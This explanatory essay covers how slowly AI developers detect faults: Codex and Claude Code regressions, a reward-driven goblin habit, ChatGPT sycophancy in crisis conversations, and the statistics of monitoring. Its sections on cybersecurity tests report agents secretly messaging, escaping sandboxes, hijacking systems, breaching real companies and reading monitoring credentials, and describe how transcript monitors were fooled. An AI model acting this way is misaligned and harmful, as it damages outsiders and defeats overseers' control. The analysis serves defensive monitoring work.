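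OpenAI first made the system simpler to study. It moved all employees to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off for some users. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, too many to test. OpenAI also rebuilt the tool's feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. A small group then spent a week thinking up possible causes and testing each one.

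They found several small problems:

- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results in evaluations. A statistical analysis of which users kept coming back lent this some support, and OpenAI removed the machines.
- A bug in constrained sampling, which forces a model's output into a required format, sometimes made Codex switch languages in mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
- When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which was risky if something interrupted it halfway.
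- Codex sometimes retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits.

When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex summarizes it, clears the window and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that the agent did worse the more often this happened in a session, and a growing share of sessions was using the feature. Users could therefore have been getting worse results on average even if the model, prompt and servers had stayed the same. Testing each new version on short tasks would not reveal such a decline.

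The team also tested two months of prompt changes, the effect of web search and every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onward, and found no regression. It reviewed more than 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model and found two stray newline characters, which made no difference. Tibo reported no conclusive large issue behind the complaints.

The search was serious, and OpenAI's willingness to publish its small faults makes the conclusion more believable. But the search missed at least one problem. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch traced a fault to a security measure that ran before the program's main code. OpenAI had first released the measure on 1 October 2025, in version 0.43, and had run evaluations on that version during its investigation. The fault remained until johnzfitch filed a report on 8 January 2026 with the cause,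 a way to reproduce it and benchmarks. OpenAI had a fix the next day, so detection took about 99 of the roughly 100 days between release and fix.

It can't have started the wave of complaints, which began about two weeks earlier. It does show that an average score is little help in finding faults that depend on a user's own setup. Complaints about Codex continued. In *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading over last month*, a user of OpenAI's forum wrote that Codex took five minutes to give a vague answer to questions that rival tools answered well in under 30 seconds. The user could have had the same impression if Codex had stayed the same and its rivals had improved.

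### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026. (Boris Cherny, who leads the product, gave the date as 3 March.) A model that reasons for longer usually gives better answers, but at high effort Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort on most tasks. The company explained the change in a dialog box and let users switch back.

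Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. This was weak evidence that they were happy with it, because people tend to keep defaults and many may not have linked their problems to the setting. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April, after 34 days.

Those 34 days don't really fit the description of an ordinary detection lag, because Anthropic knew before release that the new default would lower quality a little, and it heard the complaints early. It underestimated how much its customers would mind.

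The bug that repeatedly discarded Claude's earlier reasoning was an accident. It reached users on 26 March, and Anthropic fixed it 15 days later, on 10 April. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by staff. The bug affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments at Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

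The third change was the word-limit instruction. Anthropic released it on 16 April, together with the new model Claude Opus 4.7, and removed it on 20 April. A user who noticed a difference that week could not tell whether the model or the prompt was responsible. Anthropic found the problem only because it was already investigating older complaints. Without the two earlier problems, the instruction might have lasted much longer than four days.

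### The argument over the complaints

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, publicly reported that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Her report drew on 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). Claude used to read several files before changing anything, but now it tended to start editing straight away.

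Cherny replied on 6 April in the Hacker News discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. He said that part of the apparent fall in reasoning came from a February change that hid the reasoning from users and left it out of the saved files, but did not reduce it. He also defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users, though Anthropic abandoned it the next day.

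Cherny's point about the missing reasoning was a fair criticism of one of Laurenzo's measures. It does not explain why Claude read fewer files before editing, because those actions remained in the logs. Laurenzo's report also placed the start of the decline in late February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later blamed. One possible cause is "adaptive thinking", which Anthropic introduced on 9 February and which lets the model set the length of its own reasoning. A user in the same discussion reported that switching it off, with effort set high, restored the old performance. Another suggested that Laurenzo's team had produced so much code with dozens of agents that any model would struggle with it. Nobody has published a test that would distinguish between these explanations.

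Several people in the discussion had noticed no decline. One of them attributed this to his team's practice of always making Claude research and plan before editing, which already guarded against the behaviour described in the report. Careful users can therefore be the last to notice a fault. Others could not check their suspicions because Claude Code deleted old session files by default, after 20 days according to someone who said he had written the report.

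Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quoted Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who found Claude Code extremely sloppy over the previous two weeks. He had set effort to its maximum, so the lower default could not have affected him. The lost reasoning might explain his experience, since it would make a model forget instructions and repeat mistakes, and the dates roughly fit. When one explanation covers most of the complaints, staff can stop looking and miss a second fault that the remaining complaints point to.

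Nolan's article appeared on 14 April, when none of Anthropic's three known problems was active. Some users may not yet have installed the 10 April fix, and others were describing what they had seen in earlier weeks. So the number of complaints on a given day is a poor guide to whether a fault is present that day.

Anthropic published its full account on 23 April, after first attributing the complaints to changes it had made for users' benefit. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, who said taking a month was "crummy". His team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The article also cites tests by the company Veracode, but these are not evidence of a regression, because Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and the much older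 Opus 4.1 had done so in 51%.

Anthropic's denial that it intentionally degrades its models was harder to accept the second time. The company had knowingly chosen a default that used less computing power and scored slightly lower on intelligence in its own tests, and it told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Users who suspected that Claude was thinking less than before were right, though Anthropic had disclosed the change and the long delays gave it a good reason.

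### Whether the 2025 remedies would have caught these faults

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised remedies, mainly better evaluations and continuous testing of its production systems. These would probably have caught one of the three 2026 problems.

A better evaluation could not have prevented the lower default, because Anthropic already had the relevant result and judged the loss acceptable. Evaluations of the production servers would have missed the lost reasoning, because the servers were working correctly and the fault was in the instructions Claude Code sent them. An evaluation of the whole product would have caught the fault only if it started a task, waited more than an hour and then resumed. Few evaluations include such a pause, since engineers want results quickly.

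The bug had an effect that software could have measured. Claude Code saves money by reusing a stored copy of the conversation so far, but the bug kept discarding reasoning, which made that copy unusable. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported hitting their usage limits unusually fast. A chart of how often the stored copy couldn't be reused, with resumed sessions shown separately, might have revealed the bug within a day or two without anyone judging the quality of answers.

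More sensitive evaluations could have caught the effect of the word limits before release, as a broader set did afterwards. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

Anthropic's plan to have more staff use the public version is sensible, and OpenAI had done the same for Codex six months earlier. But this alone would not have exposed the lost reasoning, which usually stayed hidden in the public version too. Automated code review may be more promising. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code change and access to all the related code, and it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. But this was one bug, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the newer model raises on sound code.

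### Goblins

Over several releases, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. The habit was harmless, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward used in training.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this alarming and apparently did not investigate further.

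The habit grew much stronger with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI examined the reward it had used to train that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score answers with these words higher than answers to the same problem without them.

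OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to the others. OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. Training made playful answers more likely, some of them mentioned goblins, and OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples in later training. Those examples made the model even more likely to mention goblins, including to users who had never chosen Nerdy.

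OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested that model in Codex. To suppress them, the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*). Futurism's *Creature Feature* reports that a member of the Codex team confirmed on X why the ban was added. OpenAI published its account on 29 April, a day after Wired reported on the instruction.

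OpenAI measured the habit in November and found its cause about four months later. Most of that delay came from a judgment call, as it had with GPT-4o's flattery. The call was reasonable here because a few extra mentions of goblins did no harm, but the delay let the habit into the training of another model.

Developers usually compare a new model with the one before it, which makes gradual changes easy to miss. If a habit becomes 40% more common with each release, no single comparison looks dramatic, but after four releases it is almost four times as common. Also comparing each release with a fixed older model would show the whole rise. OpenAI's problem was also easier to detect because it involved a rare word, which a program can count. A slight tendency to agree with users could build up through the same loop without any particular word to search for.

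## Harm in private conversations and unseen actions by agents

When a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, the user may be satisfied, and when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers overnight, nobody may be watching. The conversation flows well and the agent makes progress on its task, so neither fault looks like poor quality. The developer often has a record of the misbehaviour from the first day, and much of the delay in noticing it happens because nobody reads that record.

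### Delusions and suicide risk

The earliest known warnings to OpenAI came from people who were pleased with ChatGPT. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other executives received emails from users describing extraordinary conversations, in which the chatbot seemed to understand them better than any person had and to explain mysteries of the universe. Altman asked senior staff to look into it, according to a New York Times investigation published that November. None of these users thought they were reporting a bug, so the fault would have been hard to recognize from their emails.

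Much of the later evidence came from partners and relatives. Rolling Stone in May and The New York Times in June described people who had lost touch with reality over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. On 4 August, four to five months after the emails, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had in some instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

OpenAI knew part of this sooner. On 2 May it admitted that the sycophantic update reinforced negative emotions, but it had already withdrawn that update. The August statement, however, was about a model that people had been using for over a year.

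On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT became his confidant over several months and encouraged his suicidal thinking. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied in court that it had caused his death, saying that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

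These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give harmful answers in between. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. This general admission doesn't establish what happened in Raine's conversations or whether they caused his death. The sycophantic update can't be the explanation, because he died 13 days before its release.

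If the allegation about the 377 messages is accurate, OpenAI's software detected signs of danger while he was still alive, but the company had no effective way to get that information to someone who could act. Better detection would not have helped much in that case.

Several American states also sued OpenAI in 2026 over harms of this kind. Their claims are allegations too, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over dated internal messages, which could show when its staff first took the problem seriously.

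OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users were in crisis on 27 October 2025. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares equal roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

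Those are counts of people in apparent distress, many of whom would have been distressed without ChatGPT. To find out how often the chatbot made things worse, OpenAI would have to look at how it answered them and what happened afterwards. Still, the company produced the estimates without waiting for complaints, and it could probably have done so earlier. In March 2025 it had published a study with MIT researchers that used software to search millions of conversations for signs of emotional attachment, and it could have searched for signs of delusion in a similar way.

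Ordinary user feedback is as bad at revealing this problem as it was at revealing flattery, because someone who believes that ChatGPT has confirmed their great discovery is likely to click thumbs-up. They may start to doubt it only weeks later, if at all, and by then they may be too embarrassed or unwell to report anything.

Tests can also miss safeguards that weaken in long conversations. A test that asks a single question about suicide measures the safeguards at the start of a conversation, where they work best. Averages over real traffic can miss the problem too. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply 0.1% of the time in most of a conversation but 5% of the time after the 200th message, and one reply in a thousand comes that late. The overall rate is then about 0.105%, barely higher than if the safeguards had held up throughout. A developer would have to measure late replies separately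 to see that they were 50 times as likely to be dangerous.

Family and friends are the most likely to recognise the danger, but they usually can't see the conversation. Raine's parents found his chats on his phone after he died. Even a relative who learns of a harmful conversation in time may not have the account access needed to show the developer the messages.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

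In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real companies. All these incidents happened during the developers' own tests of hacking ability, and none involved a model acting for a member of the public. In such a test, the developer gives a model a practice target that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The developer usually turns off the safeguards that a released product would have, to measure what the model can do.

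The table measures each delay from the break-in to the date on which the developer learned that its own model was responsible.

| Test | Break-in | Developer learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6–8 months |
| Anthropic: three later incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July 2026 | Up to 114 days |
| OpenAI: unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |
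| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Not public | By 5 August 2026 | Unknown |
| Google: Gemini | Not public | By September 2026 | Unknown |

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's delay of nine days was shorter than Anthropic's of months, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble long before the breach. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store that OpenAI had provided for a different purpose. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

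On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test. The agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the store crashed, and on 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the known weakness. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

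The agents broke into Hugging Face three days later, looking for material that would help them solve their test. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers.

OpenAI took 55 days to recognise how serious the problem was, counting from the unauthorised internet access of 26 May, and nearly all of that was recognition lag. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

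The decision of 27 June is easier to defend than it sounds, because OpenAI had told these agents to hack something, so an alarm about hacking was weak evidence of a problem. Responders needed to know whether the activity was staying inside the test, and they should have doubted that it was, because the store was used to move through the network.

The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because staff had already seen agents take over a system that the agents were only supposed to download software from. OpenAI seems to have treated this mainly as a flaw to patch, and it reported the flaw to the store's developer. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know of the message board or realise how significant the agents' communication was. People in different parts of the company had each seen some of the evidence.

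Hugging Face found the intrusion itself by connecting several alerts from its security system, which uses a language model to sort them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, so detection took at most about five days. The company knew that autonomous agents were responsible, but not which model they used or who was running them. It also promised that alerts would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. Since the attack had spread over a weekend, this may hint that the first alerts went unseen until staff returned to work.

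On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the attack to the company's own agents. Two days later, another alert went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking its internal systems. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI's own alert would probably have led it to the misbehaving agents anyway, but the company might have taken much longer to learn which outside systems they had entered if Hugging Face had not investigated so thoroughly.

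OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and staff let the test continue. A change to the response rules may therefore matter more. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

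The agents also gained access to material that could have undermined OpenAI's monitoring. The 956 stored secrets they read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of its security tool. An agent that controlled such a tool could in principle switch it off or alter what it records, so that a later search of the logs would find nothing.

### What Anthropic found in its old logs

OpenAI's disclosure of the breach on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By Friday it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At least one dated from April, so evidence had been available for about three months before Anthropic looked for it and found it within a day.

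Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environment, had left the connection open, so Claude did not need to break out of the test environment. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and copied data about its users. The company had almost the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it identified the system as real.

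None of the victims had alerted Anthropic. The company notified all three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the activity. The public registry's security system removed the malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. The removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic, which learned of the package only through the July review.

Ordinary review missed the incidents because Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts, and only afterwards, as it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has not published the sample size. If it had checked one run in ten at random, an incident confined to a single run would have had a 90% chance of going unread.

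Reading part of each transcript would not have been enough either. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent more than 1,800 actions on its legitimate target before it found the real company. The runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had time to stop them.

The July review also missed an incident. The AI agent used to search the records overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic found them in August, while assembling a complete set of records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a break-in from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing for the outside investigation therefore helped uncover the incident.

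In the January run, Claude accidentally made its practice target unreachable, which made the task impossible. It tried to end the test, but the command failed because of another configuration error, and it tried to give up seven more times. Software could have detected these repeated failed attempts without judging the model's behaviour, and an alarm might have brought an engineer to the run before Claude went looking for other machines.

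Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. Software first picked out the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is good evidence that Anthropic does not have many undiscovered break-ins, though finding all four known cases is only a modest test of the method. A search that caught each incident half the time would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also designed this search after studying the known cases, so it may be better at finding incidents that resemble them.

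Anthropic took longer to recognise what was wrong with the models' behaviour than to find the break-ins. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), because Claude had apparently believed that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. A month later it acknowledged that the incidents also reflected two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

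In an experiment that illustrates the first problem, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run piece by piece, without the preceding work, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified the systems as real about 1% of the time. Anthropic conceded in September that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written about them. Anthropic's first account shows the risk of reading logs in a hurry, because the record of the model's actions was much more reliable than the model's explanation of them.

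### Meta and Google

Meta acknowledged on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incident to a configuration error, like those at Anthropic. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

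A fault at one supplier had therefore exposed outsiders to two competing developers' models. Meta has not explained how it learned of its own case, though Anthropic's disclosure may have helped. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective after its investigation, but WUWM (2026) reported that it would not give more details at the time.

Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies, a case Willison (2026) noted on his blog. Without dates for the break-ins at Meta and Google, outsiders cannot tell whether those two companies found them in days or months.

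### Whether monitors would have noticed

Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of its first three incidents. The most successful were new ones that run during a test and stop it if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. They caught the behaviour reliably, but this was an easy test because Anthropic had built them in response to these incidents.

The hacking filters in Claude Fable 5, a released model, would also have blocked all three. The instructions alone were enough to trigger the filters, so they would have blocked a properly sealed test too, which is why Anthropic leaves them out of its hacking tests. Another safeguard, which checks an agent's actions in Claude Code before they run, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be low because that run looked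 unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise.

A monitor that uses a Claude model to read transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcripts and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

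Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect with the unreleased research model. The monitor caught that incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm, and it flagged nothing when given the transcript without the reasoning. A developer could run such a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate anything either run flags. That would have caught both incidents, but it would take more computing and probably produce more false alarms.

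## How much monitoring it takes to see a fault

A developer can find a quiet fault without waiting for complaints by grading a sample of its model's answers and checking whether more of them fail than usual. The developer chooses a measure, a baseline, a way to divide traffic into segments and an alarm threshold, and can then calculate how long a fault of a given size would probably go unnoticed. That delay can range from minutes to months, and it often depends more on the choice of segments than on the number of answers graded.

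### Choosing a measure and a baseline

The most general measure is the share of answers that fail some standard, for example by giving false information or ignoring an instruction. People can't grade enough answers by hand, so another language model usually grades them.

Narrower measures, which count a single symptom, can be far more sensitive. Suppose stray Thai characters normally appear in one English answer in 100,000, and a fault raises this to one in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 answers would then contain about ten cases, while a sample of the same size from a healthy system would usually contain none. But developers have to think of the symptom in advance, so they need a general measure too.

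The baseline is the failure rate when the product is working properly. A developer can estimate it from past traffic if the same grader judged that traffic and users were asking for similar things. The second condition is hard to meet. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the typical rate varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing system prompts in those periods, so some of the variation may have come from causes that a monitor should catch.

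If the failure rate normally varies by half a percentage point from week to week, a developer won't notice a fault that adds a sixth of a point, no matter how many answers they grade. An A/B test largely solves this problem, because weekends and news events affect both groups alike, but it requires more grading.

### How many answers to grade

Consider an invented service in which 10% of ordinary answers fail, while a faulty server's answers fail 30% of the time. If the fault affects a share *f* of the traffic, the overall failure rate rises from p₀ = 0.10 to

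p₁ = 0.10 + 0.20*f*

The developer grades *n* answers and raises an alarm if the share of failures is too high. By chance, that share varies around the true rate with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To limit false alarms to 5% of tests, the developer puts the threshold 1.645 standard errors above the baseline. To have an 80% chance of catching the fault (a "power" of 80%), the faulty rate has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold. The gap between p₀ and p₁ must therefore cover both distances, which gives

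n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The table applies this to the share of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted at first and the share it misrouted in the worst hour of August 2025. The failure rates are still invented because Anthropic did not publish any.

| What the developer samples | Share of sample with the fault | Failure rate during the fault | Graded answers needed |
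|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 0.8% | 10.16% | About 218,000 |
| All traffic | 16% | 13.2% | About 590 |
| Only the affected segment | 100% | 30% | About 20 |

The number of graded answers needed to detect a fault grows roughly with the square of the dilution. Detecting a fault that is 20 times as diluted takes about 370 times as many answers.

These figures apply only if the developer knows the baseline exactly, the grader makes no mistakes, the fault stays the same size while the sample accumulates, and the answers are independent. Answers from the same conversation tend to fail or succeed together, so the developer should take only one from each. The formula also slightly underestimates the number of answers needed when the sample is very small. An exact calculation for the last row gives 25 answers.

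If the developer has to estimate the baseline from an unchanged group, the first row becomes about 438,000 answers from each group.

Cost alone doesn't explain why a developer would not do this much grading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Clio* that using Claude models to summarize and sort 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, 218,000 answers would cost about $106. Judging whether an answer is correct takes a stronger model and more reasoning, but even at one cent per answer, it would cost about $2,200. An unstable baseline and an unreliable grader are probably bigger obstacles.

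### Choosing segments

Random sampling can still work well if the developer records which server produced each answer. In the 0.8% case, a sample of about 2,500 answers from all traffic would include 20 from the faulty servers, which is about enough to see the fault. Recording the server therefore reduces the number of answers to grade by a factor of almost 90. The developer can reduce it further by taking more answers from small segments.

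The best segments divide traffic by the places where a fault can enter, such as the model, the type of hardware, the server configuration, the sales channel and the version of the app. Others should cover particular situations, such as sessions that resume after a long pause or conversations with hundreds of messages. Five models, three types of hardware, three sales channels and ten app versions make 450 combinations, many with little traffic. Monitoring each model, each type of hardware and so on separately requires only 21 overlapping segments. A fault confined to one combination would be somewhat diluted in the segments that include it, but much less than in the overall average.

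More segments also mean more false alarms. Fifty separate tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce an average of 2.5 false alarms per round, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per test would reduce the average to one false alarm every 20 rounds. The sample needed for the fully affected segment would rise from about 20 answers to about 43, which is still a small sample.

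### Setting an alarm that runs continuously

A fixed-sample test is awkward for monitoring because nobody knows when a fault will start. If the developer tests once a week, a fault that begins on Tuesday may go undetected until Monday, and normal answers from before it began will dilute the sample. But testing every hour at the 5% level would produce more than one false alarm a day on average.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. After each observation, the total changes by

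ln(probability of this result if there is a fault ÷ probability if there is none)

In the affected segment of the invented service, the fault raises the failure rate from 10% to 30%, so each failure adds ln(0.30/0.10), or 1.10, to the total. Each good answer adds ln(0.70/0.90), or −0.25. If the total falls below zero, the method resets it to zero so that months of good answers can't hide a new fault.

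While the servers are healthy, the total falls by an average of 0.12 per answer and keeps returning to zero. Once the fault begins, the total rises by an average of 0.154 per answer. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives an example with 400 data points and a change at the 200th, in which CUSUM raised the alarm at the 212th.

The figure of 0.154 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between faulty and healthy answers, which measures how much evidence each observation provides on average. It gives a simple approximation for the delay:

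average delay ≈ ln(average number of observations between false alarms) ÷ divergence

The logarithm appears because a healthy system rarely builds up a high total by chance. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), raising the threshold makes the time between false alarms grow exponentially, while the delay grows only in proportion to the threshold. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only about 15 graded answers to the delay in this segment. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that no other method can do much better when false alarms are very rare, because the same ratio is also a lower limit on the delay. That paper applies the limit to single answers, where its signals provide about 3.5 units of evidence per token, more than 20 times as much as each graded answer provides here.

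### Calculating the delay

Suppose the developer grades 10,000 answers a day and will tolerate one false alarm every 100 days, or every million answers. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. If every graded answer came from the affected segment, the divergence would be 0.154 and the delay would be 13.8/0.154, or about 90 answers. If the graded answers came from all traffic and the fault affected 16% of it, the divergence would be 0.0052 and the delay would be about 2,600 answers, or a little over six hours of grading.

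With 0.8% of traffic affected, the divergence falls to 0.000014 and the formula gives a delay of about 980,000 answers, or 98 days. This is far too high an estimate, because the formula works only when the time between false alarms is very long compared with the delay, and here the two are almost equal. A better approximation, which treats the total as a continuous random walk, gives about 138,000 answers, or two weeks. The simple formula also overstates the other two delays, but by less than a factor of two.

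Dividing the same work among 50 segments would give each one 200 graded answers a day. To keep the overall rate at one false alarm every 100 days, each segment could have one every 5,000 days, which is again one per million graded answers. If the fault covered one whole segment, detection would take about 90 of that segment's graded answers, or 11 hours instead of two weeks, without any more grading or false alarms overall.

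Keeping a separate total for each segment helps only if the fault is concentrated in some of the segments. If it affects 0.8% of answers in every segment, each segment's total will rise very slowly, and a single total for all traffic would work better. A developer should keep both kinds of total.

CUSUM also requires a guess at the size of the fault. A total designed to detect a jump in the failure rate from 10% to 30% would tend to drift downward if the rate were 13.2%, so it would raise an alarm only by chance. Running several totals on the same graded answers, each designed for a different size of fault, solves most of this problem without extra grading.

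### Faults too rare for ordinary tests

For a very rare and dangerous behaviour, the first problem is to see it at all. If it occurs with probability *p* in each answer, the chance that it never appears in *n* independent answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

The chance of missing the behaviour in n answers falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3, where p is the behaviour's rate. A developer therefore needs about 3/p answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used this rule to estimate that their test of 100,000 conversations could detect a behaviour with a rate of about 0.003%.

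If a behaviour occurs once in a million answers, a developer would need to check about three million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A test of 10,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of showing it. But a service that handles 40 million requests a day would produce about 40 cases in that time. A developer could run a large test and see nothing wrong, and the behaviour could still reach users within an hour of release.

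One example is often too few to recognize a new kind of fault. Williams and colleagues, searching for new misbehaviour in ChatGPT, assumed that their method would reliably notice a type only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. With about 700,000 sampled answers, they could rule out only faults that occur in at least 0.0029% of answers. That is almost seven times the rate the 3/p rule gives for seeing a fault once.

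*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating some risks before any bad answer appears. Each prompt has some probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if the model has behaved well every time someone has tried that prompt. A developer can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's word probabilities. Most prompts have a tiny probability of producing the behaviour, so much of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, and a deployment larger than the tests will include worse prompts than they did.

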